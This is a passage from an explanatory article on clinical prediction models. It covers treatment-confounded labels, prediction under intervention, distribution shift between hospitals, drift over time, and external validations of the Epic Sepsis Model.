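Developers who notice a pattern like the one for asthma can repair the model in several ways, but none is fully satisfactory. Deleting asthma from the invented model would give all 2,000 patients a predicted risk of 8.25%, still far below the 20% that patients with asthma face under standard care. In a real model, related predictors such as wheezing could also restore part of the pattern. A clinician can set the asthma term to a positive value by hand, but the size of the correction is a matter of opinion. Developers could also label every patient with asthma as having died, to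 reflect the care they needed, but Caruana and colleagues concede that this confuses care with death.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A more general correction changes what the model estimates. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome *Y* among patients with characteristics *X* under whatever care they received. Prediction under intervention estimates E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*], the average outcome if all of those patients received treatment *a*. For the invented patients with asthma, E[*Y* | *X*] is 6.5%, but the hospital needs E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*], where *a* is standard care.

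Nobody observed what would have happened to the 900 intensive care patients under standard care. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how little can be learned from the data alone in such a case. The death rate if all 1,000 patients had received standard care could be anywhere from 2% (20 in 1,000), if all 900 would have survived, to 92%, if all 900 would have died. The range is 90 percentage points wide because 90% of the patients did not receive standard care.

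Only assumptions about how doctors chose the treatment can narrow that range. If the 100 patients under standard care were otherwise like the 900, the true figure is 20%. If doctors had picked the mildest cases for standard care, it is higher. More records can settle which is right only if they also contain the facts on which doctors based the choice.

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets which treatment. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, describe a common way of using trial results, the treatment offset model. Developers take the effect of a drug from trials, fix it in the model and estimate everything else from patient records. Fixing the effect matters because estimates from patient records often have the opposite sign to the drug's causal effect. Sperrin and colleagues note that this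 is common for blood pressure drugs. One likely reason is that doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk.

The method assumes that the drug works as well in the model's patients as it did in the trial. It also requires an effect estimated for patients with given values of the model's predictors, because on some common scales, such as the odds ratio, a trial's average effect does not equal the effect among such patients.

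The model can also count a drug's benefit twice when doctors reassess a patient who is already taking it. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 has a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke, and a drug would reduce that risk to 8% by lowering the pressure to 130. At the next visit, the pressure is 130, which by itself lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The model then applies the drug's 20% relative reduction again and predicts a risk of 6.4%.

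Sperrin and colleagues solve this by entering the blood pressure from before treatment, here 140, for as long as the patient takes the drug. This assumes that the untreated pressure would not have changed over the years. In tests on the records of 4 million people in the UK, the corrected version avoided the treatment offset model's inconsistent risks over time and ranked patients about as well.

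They also built a version for decisions among several treatments, including changes in diet and exercise that patient records rarely capture. It predicts risk under each treatment from that treatment's effect on risk factors such as blood pressure. The developer has to know which risk factors a treatment affects, and must assume that a given fall in blood pressure lowers risk by the same amount whether it comes from a drug or from exercise. This version was less well calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Combining it with an ordinary prediction model for the first visit reduced the gap to about 0.1 points. Observed risk reflects only the treatments people actually had, so even a gap of zero would not confirm the predictions for the alternatives.

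The difficulty of checking such predictions also limits more ambitious methods. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) simulates how the records of patients admitted with COVID-19 might have continued if some of their characteristics had been different. It does not simulate different medication choices, partly because no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating the results. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) also warns that a model that is accurate under current treatment practices may not give reliable advice about alternatives.

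### Death as a stand-in for palliative need

Palliative care relieves the symptoms and distress of serious illness. It often starts only in the last weeks of life, partly because doctors tend to overestimate how long patients will live. Developers have therefore built models to find patients who could benefit from it earlier. Hospitals do not routinely record who needs palliative care, but they can find out who has died and when, so the usual label is death within a year.

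A patient's risk of dying soon often doesn't match their need for palliative care. A patient with advancing dementia may need palliative care for several years before dying. Another patient may die next month of a sudden blood clot, with no earlier symptoms to relieve. A perfect model of one-year mortality would give the patient with the clot the higher score. Death is a better label for advance care planning, in which staff record patients' wishes before they become too ill to express them. However, it still misses people who will lose that ability long before they die.

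Clinicians' decisions can affect even a label based on death. Hospitals do not have a record of every death, so researchers at one urban hospital combined its records with purchased national death data and discharges to hospice. Counting hospice discharges made sense because the hospital often lost track of those patients before they died. But doctors and patients decide whether to use hospice, so the model learned in part to predict who already gets end-of-life care.

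The predictors can record such decisions too. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts death in intensive care from all the available data. It would learn that patients tend to die after staff remove the breathing tube and switch off the ventilator. Its performance would be nearly perfect, but it would be useless because the clinicians would already have decided to stop ventilation.

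Because a death has a fixed date, developers are tempted to select patients by working backwards from it. The team at the urban hospital compared this approach with selecting patients forward in time, using the same label and algorithm for both. Looking back from each patient's death or last recorded visit for a suitable admission gave one example per patient, but kept only 23,579 of 98,946 admissions. Taking admissions as they occurred and following the patients forward kept 92,148.

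Working backwards removes much of what makes the task hard in practice, such as repeated admissions of the same person. The team then tested both models on the following year's admissions, including readmissions, patients with short histories and patients who died within days. The backward model had an AUROC of 0.83, and the forward model had 0.88. The backward model's PPV and sensitivity at a given threshold also changed sharply between its own test set and the new admissions, so a hospital that had chosen its threshold on that test set would have received a different mix of alerts than it expected. Some of the difference in AUROC may reflect the larger number of admissions in the forward cohort.

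Selecting patients as they arrive makes the training patients more like those the model will be used on, but the label is still death. Training on need itself would require palliative care specialists to review the charts of a sample of admissions and judge which patients could have used their help. That assumes the notes describe symptoms well enough and that the specialists agree. In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues point to well-documented disagreement among specialists in several fields and recommend using more than one reviewer. They also want developers to keep the uncertainty in the label. If three of five reviewers see a need, the label could be 0.6 instead of yes. Adding reviewers reduces the effect of chance disagreement, but the label will still miss needs that all of them have learned to overlook.

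### High risk without much to gain

Even a model that predicted the right outcome under a stated treatment could send help to the wrong patients, like the comatose patient for whom a care coordinator can do little. If *Y* is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, there are three quantities to keep apart:

- predicted risk under usual care, E[*Y* | *X*], which an ordinary model estimates,
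- risk without treatment, E[*Y*(0) | *X*],
- benefit, E[*Y*(0) | *X*] − E[*Y*(1) | *X*], the fall in risk that the treatment brings about.

Suppose a hospital has three types of patient, C, D and E, and can offer a treatment to 100 more people. In the past, doctors gave it to none of the C patients, 20% of the D patients and 90% of the E patients. Within each type, treated and untreated patients were equally ill.

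| Type | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Benefit | Predicted risk under usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 58% | 2 points | 60% |
| D | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 27% |
| E | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 13% |

The last column is the average of the two risks, weighted by the share of patients who received the treatment. For E, it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. An ordinary model therefore ranks the patients C, D, E, the reverse of their order by benefit. Treating 100 C patients prevents 2 deaths, whereas treating 100 E patients who would otherwise go untreated prevents 30. Ranking by risk without treatment moves E ahead of D, but C still comes first.

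Ranking patients by their risk without treatment also ranks them by benefit when the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it reduced everyone's risk by a quarter, the benefits would be 15 points for C, 10 for E and 7.5 for D, in the same order as the risks. Doctors often assume this when they apply a single percentage reduction from a trial to all their patients, but the assumption needs to be checked for each treatment. Side effects can also change the order. Blood thinners prevent strokes but cause bleeding, so a patient at high risk of both may gain less than one with a moderate risk of stroke and little risk of bleeding.

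Checking who benefits most requires randomised data, and more of it than showing that a treatment works on average. Suppose a trial enrols 400 patients each of types D and E and treats half of each. If the results match the table, 80 of the 200 untreated E patients and 20 of the 200 treated ones die, compared with 60 and 30 for D. The estimated benefit is 15 percentage points larger for E, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 26 points. With only 100 patients of each type, the interval would include zero. Real models divide patients by dozens of characteristics, so estimates of who benefits most usually depend on modelling assumptions as well as on the trial data.

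A hospital that relies on trial results also assumes that its own patients respond as the trial's patients did, and that the trial measured the outcome the hospital cares about. Some decisions will never be tested in a trial because, as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to randomise or otherwise change patients' care just to obtain unbiased data. For example, no hospital would randomly send pneumonia patients with asthma home to find out how many die, so a model for these patients has to rely on existing records and on assumptions about how doctors chose the treatment.

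## How one hospital's data shape a model

Existing records reflect the place and period they come from as well as the treatment decisions in them. Let *X* be a patient's predictors and *Y* the label. The joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) gives the frequency of every combination of the two among a hospital's patients, and it factors in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X* | *Y*)

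P(*X*) describes which patients the hospital sees, and P(*Y*) is how common the outcome is among them. P(*Y* | *X*) is the risk for patients with given predictors, which is what a clinical prediction model estimates. P(*X* | *Y*) describes how the predictors are distributed among patients with and without the outcome. Distribution shift is any difference in P(*X*, *Y*) between training and use. These parts rarely change one at a time, and the right correction depends on which have stayed the same.

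### Changes in patients, risks and records

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, define case-mix shift as a change in P(*X*) that leaves P(*Y* | *X*) unchanged. For example, a new clinic might bring a hospital older patients whose risk at any given age is the same as before. With unlimited training data and some overlap between the two populations, the shift would do no harm, because the model would have learned the right risk for everyone. With limited data, a model is most accurate for the kinds of patients who were common in training, and those patients may be rare where the model is used.

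Case-mix shift can also lower the AUROC of a model whose predicted risks are all correct. The invented model with four risk levels had an AUROC of 0.89 on 1,000 patients. Suppose a second hospital sees only the 200 patients with risks of 60% and 20%, because family doctors treat the rest. The predicted risks are still correct, but the AUROC falls to 0.71 because the patients who were easiest to rank below the sick ones are no longer included.

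A lower AUROC at a new hospital is weak evidence that a model has learned the wrong risks. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring how closely each new patient resembles the training patients. In all the hospital comparisons, prediction error rose as similarity fell. A conventional test suggested that the model was unsuitable for one hospital, but the paper argues that this conclusion can change after accounting for similarity.

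A change in P(*Y* | *X*) is more serious, because the model is then wrong even about patients whose predictors match those of patients in the training data. If a hospital gave pneumonia patients with asthma standard care, for example, their death rate would be higher than in the records from the 1990s. *When Validation Fails* (2025) reports a possible case from blood pressure prediction. The researchers trained a model on intensive care records from one Boston hospital and tested it on 1,060 records from a database of many US hospitals. R², the share of variation that a model explains, fell from 0.21 to −0.12, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone, even though the model used only predictors that both databases contained and defined in the same way. But the model was weak to begin with and the test was small, so changed relationships may not be the only cause.

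Distribution shift can also come from a change in what staff measure and record. Otokiti and colleagues give the example of a hospital that starts to require more lactate tests. This would affect any model that, like Duke's, uses lactate orders as a predictor, even if sepsis remained equally common.

| Policy | Lactate test | Patients | With sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Ordered | 100 | 40 | 40% |
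| Old | Not ordered | 900 | 20 | 2% |
| New | Ordered | 400 | 54 | 14% |
| New | Not ordered | 600 | 6 | 1% |

A model that had learned the old shares, and whose only input was whether staff had ordered the test, would predict about 173 cases under the new policy instead of 60, even though neither the patients nor the disease has changed. New record software and revised disease codes can have similar effects. Researchers trained the pancreatic cancer model in *PANCDetect* on insurance claims, and it performed worse on hospital records. They attribute this mainly to differences in coding, available variables and missing data, along with differences between the patients.

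### The same alert where the outcome is rarer

Suppose an alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% is used first at a hospital where 10% of patients have the outcome, then at one where 2% do. Per 1,000 patients, the alerts at each hospital are as follows:

| Prevalence | Patients with the outcome | Correct alerts | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
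| 2% | 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Staff at the first hospital get 1.5 false alarms for each correct alert, and staff at the second get about 8. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals. If the second hospital's cases are milder or at an earlier stage, the alert will probably miss more of them, which would lower PPV to below 11%.

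The predicted risks need correcting too. Take a patient with a predicted risk of 30% at the first hospital:

- The odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
- The odds of the outcome are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 at the first hospital and 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 at the second, a ratio of 0.184.
- The corrected odds are 0.43 × 0.184 = 0.079, which is a risk of about 7%.

This correction assumes that the 30% was well calibrated at the first hospital and that P(*X* | *Y*) is the same at both. The second assumption means that patients with the outcome have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals, as do patients without it, and only the proportions of the two groups differ. In a logistic regression, the correction lowers the intercept, the model's constant term, by 1.69. Otokiti and colleagues describe an intercept adjustment as the simplest kind of update and note that it assumes each risk factor still carries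 the same risk.

The correction is wrong if the outcome is rarer only because of case-mix shift. Suppose the second hospital sees younger patients and the model already includes age. A predicted risk of 30% is then still right, and cutting it to 7% would make a patient who needs attention look low-risk. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, point out that the underlying difference between places is how common the causes of a disease are, such as diet, genetics and exposure to drugs. A model can account for a cause only if it is among the predictors. A hospital cannot tell from the two prevalence figures whether the model already accounts for the difference. It has to check what proportion of its own patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome.

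### How local practice leaves an imprint

Computer diagnosis models have had trouble transferring between hospitals from the start. According to Lasko and colleagues, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Two decades later, Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could use one hospital's data to build a diagnostic program that worked at others, because large surveys had shown that diseases vary in frequency and presentation from place to place.

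Some failures come from avoidable mistakes. A developer may fit chance patterns in the training data, define the outcome differently from the hospital that uses the model, or apply the model to a question it was not trained on, as with the pneumonia patients with asthma. Information about the outcome can also leak into the training data, for example if a developer cuts off some patients' records when sepsis begins but keeps the records of patients without sepsis until discharge. The model can then learn that coming off a ventilator, which often happens shortly before discharge, means a patient doesn't have sepsis.

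Lasko and colleagues mainly discuss the problems that remain after a careful developer has removed such mistakes. Nobody can directly observe most disease processes, such as the death of heart muscle. Staff decide which tests to run, when, and on which machine, so the recorded results, like the stroke diagnoses, differ from what the hospital would find by testing everyone. Local codes and financial incentives then affect how the results enter the record. All of this varies between hospitals, so Lasko and colleagues doubt that any recorded predictor means exactly the same thing everywhere.

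A powerful model can use these differences. It may learn, for instance, what it indicates about a patient when a particular doctor orders a test or the laboratory runs it on a weekend. Many researchers call such patterns shortcuts and consider them a kind of cheating. Lasko and colleagues disagree, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. The information is useful as long as local practice stays the same. They expect that removing every predictor affected by local practice would badly reduce accuracy, because few predictors would remain.

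One proposal is to split the model in two. Each hospital trains a process model on its own data to estimate the patient's underlying condition from the local records. All hospitals share a disease model, which predicts the outcome from that estimate. If the estimates are accurate enough, the hospital's practices no longer affect the disease model's predictions.

A system that used eye scans to recommend referrals to specialists made errors in 5.5% of cases on its own test set but in 46% on images from a different type of scanner. Its developers had built one network to map the layers of tissue in the eye and another to make a recommendation from the map. Retraining only the mapping network reduced the error rate on the second type of scanner to 3%.

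This worked because people can see the tissue layers and label them. Hospital records contain no such labels for most diseases, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal. They accepted that retraining a whole model on local data can work well, but they preferred two models, partly for scientific reasons. The disease model would contain medical knowledge that hospitals could share, and the process models would show how care differs between them. As far as they knew, no one had measured how much transfer failure comes from local practice and how much from avoidable mistakes, so their view that local practice causes many of the failures is plausible but untested.

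### The X-ray network that recognised the hospital

An early study of chest X-rays had already shown that a model can exploit such hospital-specific patterns. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 images from three US sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

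A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined. Its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's and 0.815 on Indiana's. The combined figure can be higher than both the Mount Sinai and NIH figures because most comparisons between a patient with pneumonia and one without involve two different hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images showed, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

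A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Technicians place metal markers beside the patient to show left and right, and these helped the network, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. A network could also tell, without error, whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model trained only on one hospital's patients can therefore also learn to predict pneumonia from where an image was taken.

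A network can recognise the hospital, but that doesn't prove the pneumonia network did. For stronger evidence, the researchers drew new samples in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on held-out images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
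| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on held-out images. The gain did not carry over to Indiana, where the measured AUROC was lower than with the even split.

The study also gives a real example of the prevalence calculation. A network trained at Mount Sinai had a PPV of 48% there and 1.1% in Indiana when the threshold was set to catch 95% of cases at each hospital. The lower prevalence in Indiana would have reduced PPV to about 1.7% even if specificity had stayed the same.

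Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the difference in prevalence came from how pneumonia was defined. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, which makes its figures imprecise. Networks trained at a single hospital did slightly worse in Indiana than at that hospital, but the differences could have been due to chance.

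### Transfer between hospitals in 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that how well a model transfers depends heavily on the outcome it predicts. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took two neural networks trained on intensive care patients in Boston and applied them unchanged to three other databases.

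| Patients | AUROC for death | AUROC for discharge within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.942 | 0.716 |
| Many US hospitals | 0.834 | 0.552 |
| Bern | 0.868 | 0.570 |
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.651 |

In Amsterdam, the predictions of death were no better than chance. The researchers had checked that the units and data fields matched, and retraining on local patients restored good performance, so they attribute the drop to distribution shift. The discharge network did poorly at all three new locations. Pardo and colleagues argue that a patient's physiology is linked to death in similar ways everywhere, but the timing of discharge depends on how a hospital organises its care. Amsterdam had the worst result of the three for death but the best for discharge, so whether a hospital counts as similar depends on the outcome being predicted.

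The figures for death apply only to the last 48 hours of each stay, when many dying patients are already visibly deteriorating. Pardo and colleagues say these figures do not support using the network for early warning. The Boston figure is also inflated, because most of the test patients there had been in the training data.

Researchers disagree about whether complex models transfer less well. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared models of death, length of stay and readmission between intensive care units in Dresden and Boston. Simpler models, such as those that add up a separate curve for each predictor, kept their performance better than complex ones. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports the opposite. On the Boston data, which were new to all the models, deep learning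 had an AUROC of about 0.96 when predicting with no lead time, compared with 0.63 for logistic regression. The paper attributes this to the deep models' ability to follow measurements over time, an advantage that comes more from the inputs a model can use than from its complexity. All the models did much worse when predicting 72 hours ahead, when a warning would be more useful.

Foundation models for health records are a newer attempt to avoid this problem. Developers train a large model on millions of patient histories without choosing an outcome to predict. The model turns each new patient's history into a list of numbers, and a hospital then trains a small prediction model on those numbers and its own outcomes. Only the large model's way of summarizing patients has to work across hospitals, because each hospital learns P(*Y* | *X*) from its own data.

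Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested a foundation model built from the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. Its average AUROC across eight outcomes was 0.880 at a children's hospital in Toronto and 0.828 at a hospital in Boston. Conventional models trained entirely on local data averaged 0.855 and 0.807, but the differences could be due to chance. Further training on local records clearly improved the foundation model, to 0.901 and 0.848. For long hospital stays, however, the conventional local models were better at both hospitals, which is consistent with the poor transfer of discharge predictions from Boston.

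Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, applied the same Stanford model to 81,371 admissions at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to predict length of stay. The Stanford model explained 70.5% of the variation, compared with 68.5% for a model that counted the codes in each record. The counting model was slightly better in rehabilitation and oncology. It was also better for patients with more than one admission, although a foundation model might be expected to gain most from a long history. The Stanford model's vocabulary had equivalents for only 36% of the Italian drug codes, compared with 98% of the diagnosis codes.

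Nicora and colleagues conclude that the model generalises to Italy, but the gain of two percentage points is modest. Part of the 70.5% also comes from differences between departments, because rehabilitation patients stay much longer than surgical ones. Within departments, the share explained was at most 60%. The researchers consider the errors, typically about three days, too large for clinical use.

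Other findings on pretrained models are mixed. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tested a language model pretrained at a New York health system on predicting readmission in Boston. Fine-tuning the model on Boston's readmission data instead of New York's improved the AUROC by only 1.2%. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), however, says that foundation models for records routinely lose substantial performance when they move between institutions. It suggests looking for groups of patients who are common at the new hospital but were rare at the old one, and adapting the model where the two hospitals overlap. How much overlap this requires is still unknown.

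*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of returning to intensive care. Each of the three hospitals using it has a version trained on its own patients, because such models often do badly at hospitals they weren't trained on. Training a separate version for each hospital is slow and expensive, and smaller hospitals may not have enough data.

### Drift at one hospital

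A hospital that trains its own model still uses it on later patients. Lasko and colleagues define a site as a location in both time and space, so the same hospital five years later counts as a different site. The same parts of P(*X*, *Y*) can change over that time, and staff may not notice because nobody has installed anything new.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, looked for such changes at two German hospitals. Hospital M is a community hospital, and hospital H specialises in heart disease and diabetes. At each, the researchers trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on earlier patients, then tested them on each later year up to 2021. The AUROCs stayed between 0.90 and 0.98, with no significant change from year to year. The alerts were less stable, for example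 in the sepsis models.

| Sepsis model | First test year | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital M: patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.66% |
| Hospital M: patients with an alert | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Hospital H: patients with sepsis | 3.70% | 3.89% |
| Hospital H: patients with an alert | 12.8% | 12.8% |

At hospital M, the share of patients with an alert rose by almost half while sepsis stayed as common as before. Even if the model had caught every case, PPV would have fallen from 14% to 10%. The rise began before the COVID-19 pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably reflects more observations being recorded for each patient rather than a change in illness. Records also grew at hospital H, but its alert rate did not rise.

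Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at hospital M, and slightly for sepsis at hospital H, but not for kidney injury at either. To test whether rarity explained the difference, the researchers reduced the size of the kidney injury data and the share of cases, but calibration still did not shift. They suspect the difference comes from the labels, because kidney injury was defined by laboratory values, while sepsis and delirium came from diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge, which depend on coding habits. At hospital H, recorded delirium had risen as staff worked to recognise it better, so the researchers discarded the data from before 2017.

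The researchers conclude that the shifts did not affect the models' clinical usefulness, because net benefit, a score that weighs correct alerts against false alarms, did not change significantly. But at hospital M's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, about 36 false alarms offset one correct alert in that score, so several more false alarms per 100 patients barely affect it, though they might matter to the nurses who answer them. The models also made their predictions at the end of each stay, with all the information available, so the study provides little evidence about drift in early warnings. Most of the researchers work for Dedalus, a health software company.

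In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, every model for predicting death in intensive care did worse on 4,878 patients from a separate period than on its original test set. The model whose AUROC fell least was poorly calibrated.

A successful model can itself cause drift. Otokiti and colleagues note that the more a model improves outcomes, the faster it is likely to degrade. Suppose an alert correctly identifies 100 patients with a 30% risk, and early treatment prevents half of the expected cases. The new records show 15 cases instead of 30, so the model appears to overestimate risk. A model retrained on those records would predict a risk of about 15% for similar patients, and the alert might stop firing for people who stay well only because it prompts early treatment.

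Developers also have to decide how far back their training data should go. Older records add patients but may predate changes at the hospital. Using 166,394 records of Swedish heart attack patients, Elayan and colleagues tested a method that gives older records more weight the more they resemble recent ones. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close together. When recent patients were scarce and the case mix had only partly changed, the weighted model had a slope of 0.98, better than the alternatives. With enough recent patients, a model trained on them alone had a better slope than the weighted model, 0.95 against 0.92. The method corrects only for changes in P(*X*), so it would not help with a new lactate policy or a new way of coding delirium.

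## The Epic Sepsis Model at different hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model runs at hundreds of US hospitals, so researchers can compare one product across many places. Its maker, Epic Systems, has about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic record software. The company released version 1 of the model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. Both give each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital sets its own alert threshold.

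Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a regression equation with the same weights at every hospital. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients before using it. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

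### Version 1 and its billing-code label

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation. Epic's own documents reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

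The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that, with the threshold at a score of 6, the model alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). It caught the other 843, which gave it a PPV of 12%. All but 183 of those 843 had already received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

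Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the label, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a composite of two definitions. One came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the other accepted a diagnosis code only alongside signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful.

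A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but not when it began, and an early warning depends on that timing. The missing time matters more because version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 12:15, and a clerk codes the stay as sepsis a week later. Judged against the code, the jump counts as a correct prediction, even though it only repeats what the doctor already suspected.

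A later Michigan study tested for this by keeping only the scores from before treatment began. The AUROC of version 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

The label cannot explain all of the variation, because version 1's performance also varied widely between hospitals in a single study. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% did. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Such patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood results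 without sepsis, which probably makes sepsis harder to detect in them.

### The meta-analysis of Epic's tools

The AUROCs for the nine hospitals come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which collected 22 outside tests of Epic's models published up to August 2025. Five models had enough studies to calculate an average.

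| Epic model | Average AUROC in outside tests | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death within a year (end-of-life care index) | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration model performed almost as well as Epic had reported, so not every vendor figure is inflated. The gap is large for the sepsis model, but the average comes from three studies rather than 22. One covered the nine hospitals, and the other two were both done at the University of Michigan.

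The average is also a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, describes uncertainty about the mean, and several of the nine hospitals fell outside it. A prediction interval is more useful to a buyer because it estimates where the result at a new hospital would fall. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports one for machine-learning sepsis models in general. The average AUROC over 34 studies was 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933, but the prediction interval ran from 0.660 to 0.983.

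Even that average is probably too high for models in daily use. Most of the 34 studies looked back at old records, many of them reused the same public intensive care data, and where a study offered several models, the reviewers could take the one that performed best. (One of the affiliations listed on the review is a company, AITRICS.)

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* includes Epic's response to the meta-analysis. A spokesperson said that the studies had largely tested first-generation models, that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that independent researchers had validated it at four health systems. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

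The point about versions is correct, since none of the three sepsis studies tested version 2. But it is less reassuring for the organisations that still ran version 1 in 2025, and version 2's results were mixed in the four-system study that Epic cites in its defence.

### Version 2 at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation* tested version 2 of the model at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Wong and Singh worked on both this study and the 2021 test. The study covers 227,091 encounters, including emergency department visits that did not lead to admission. Patients developed sepsis in 7,401 of these encounters. Each health system had retrained the model on its own records, and all four used the same definition of sepsis.

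| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| Sepsis incidence before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
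| PPV per encounter at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same patients, version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. But even with version 2, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, largely because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

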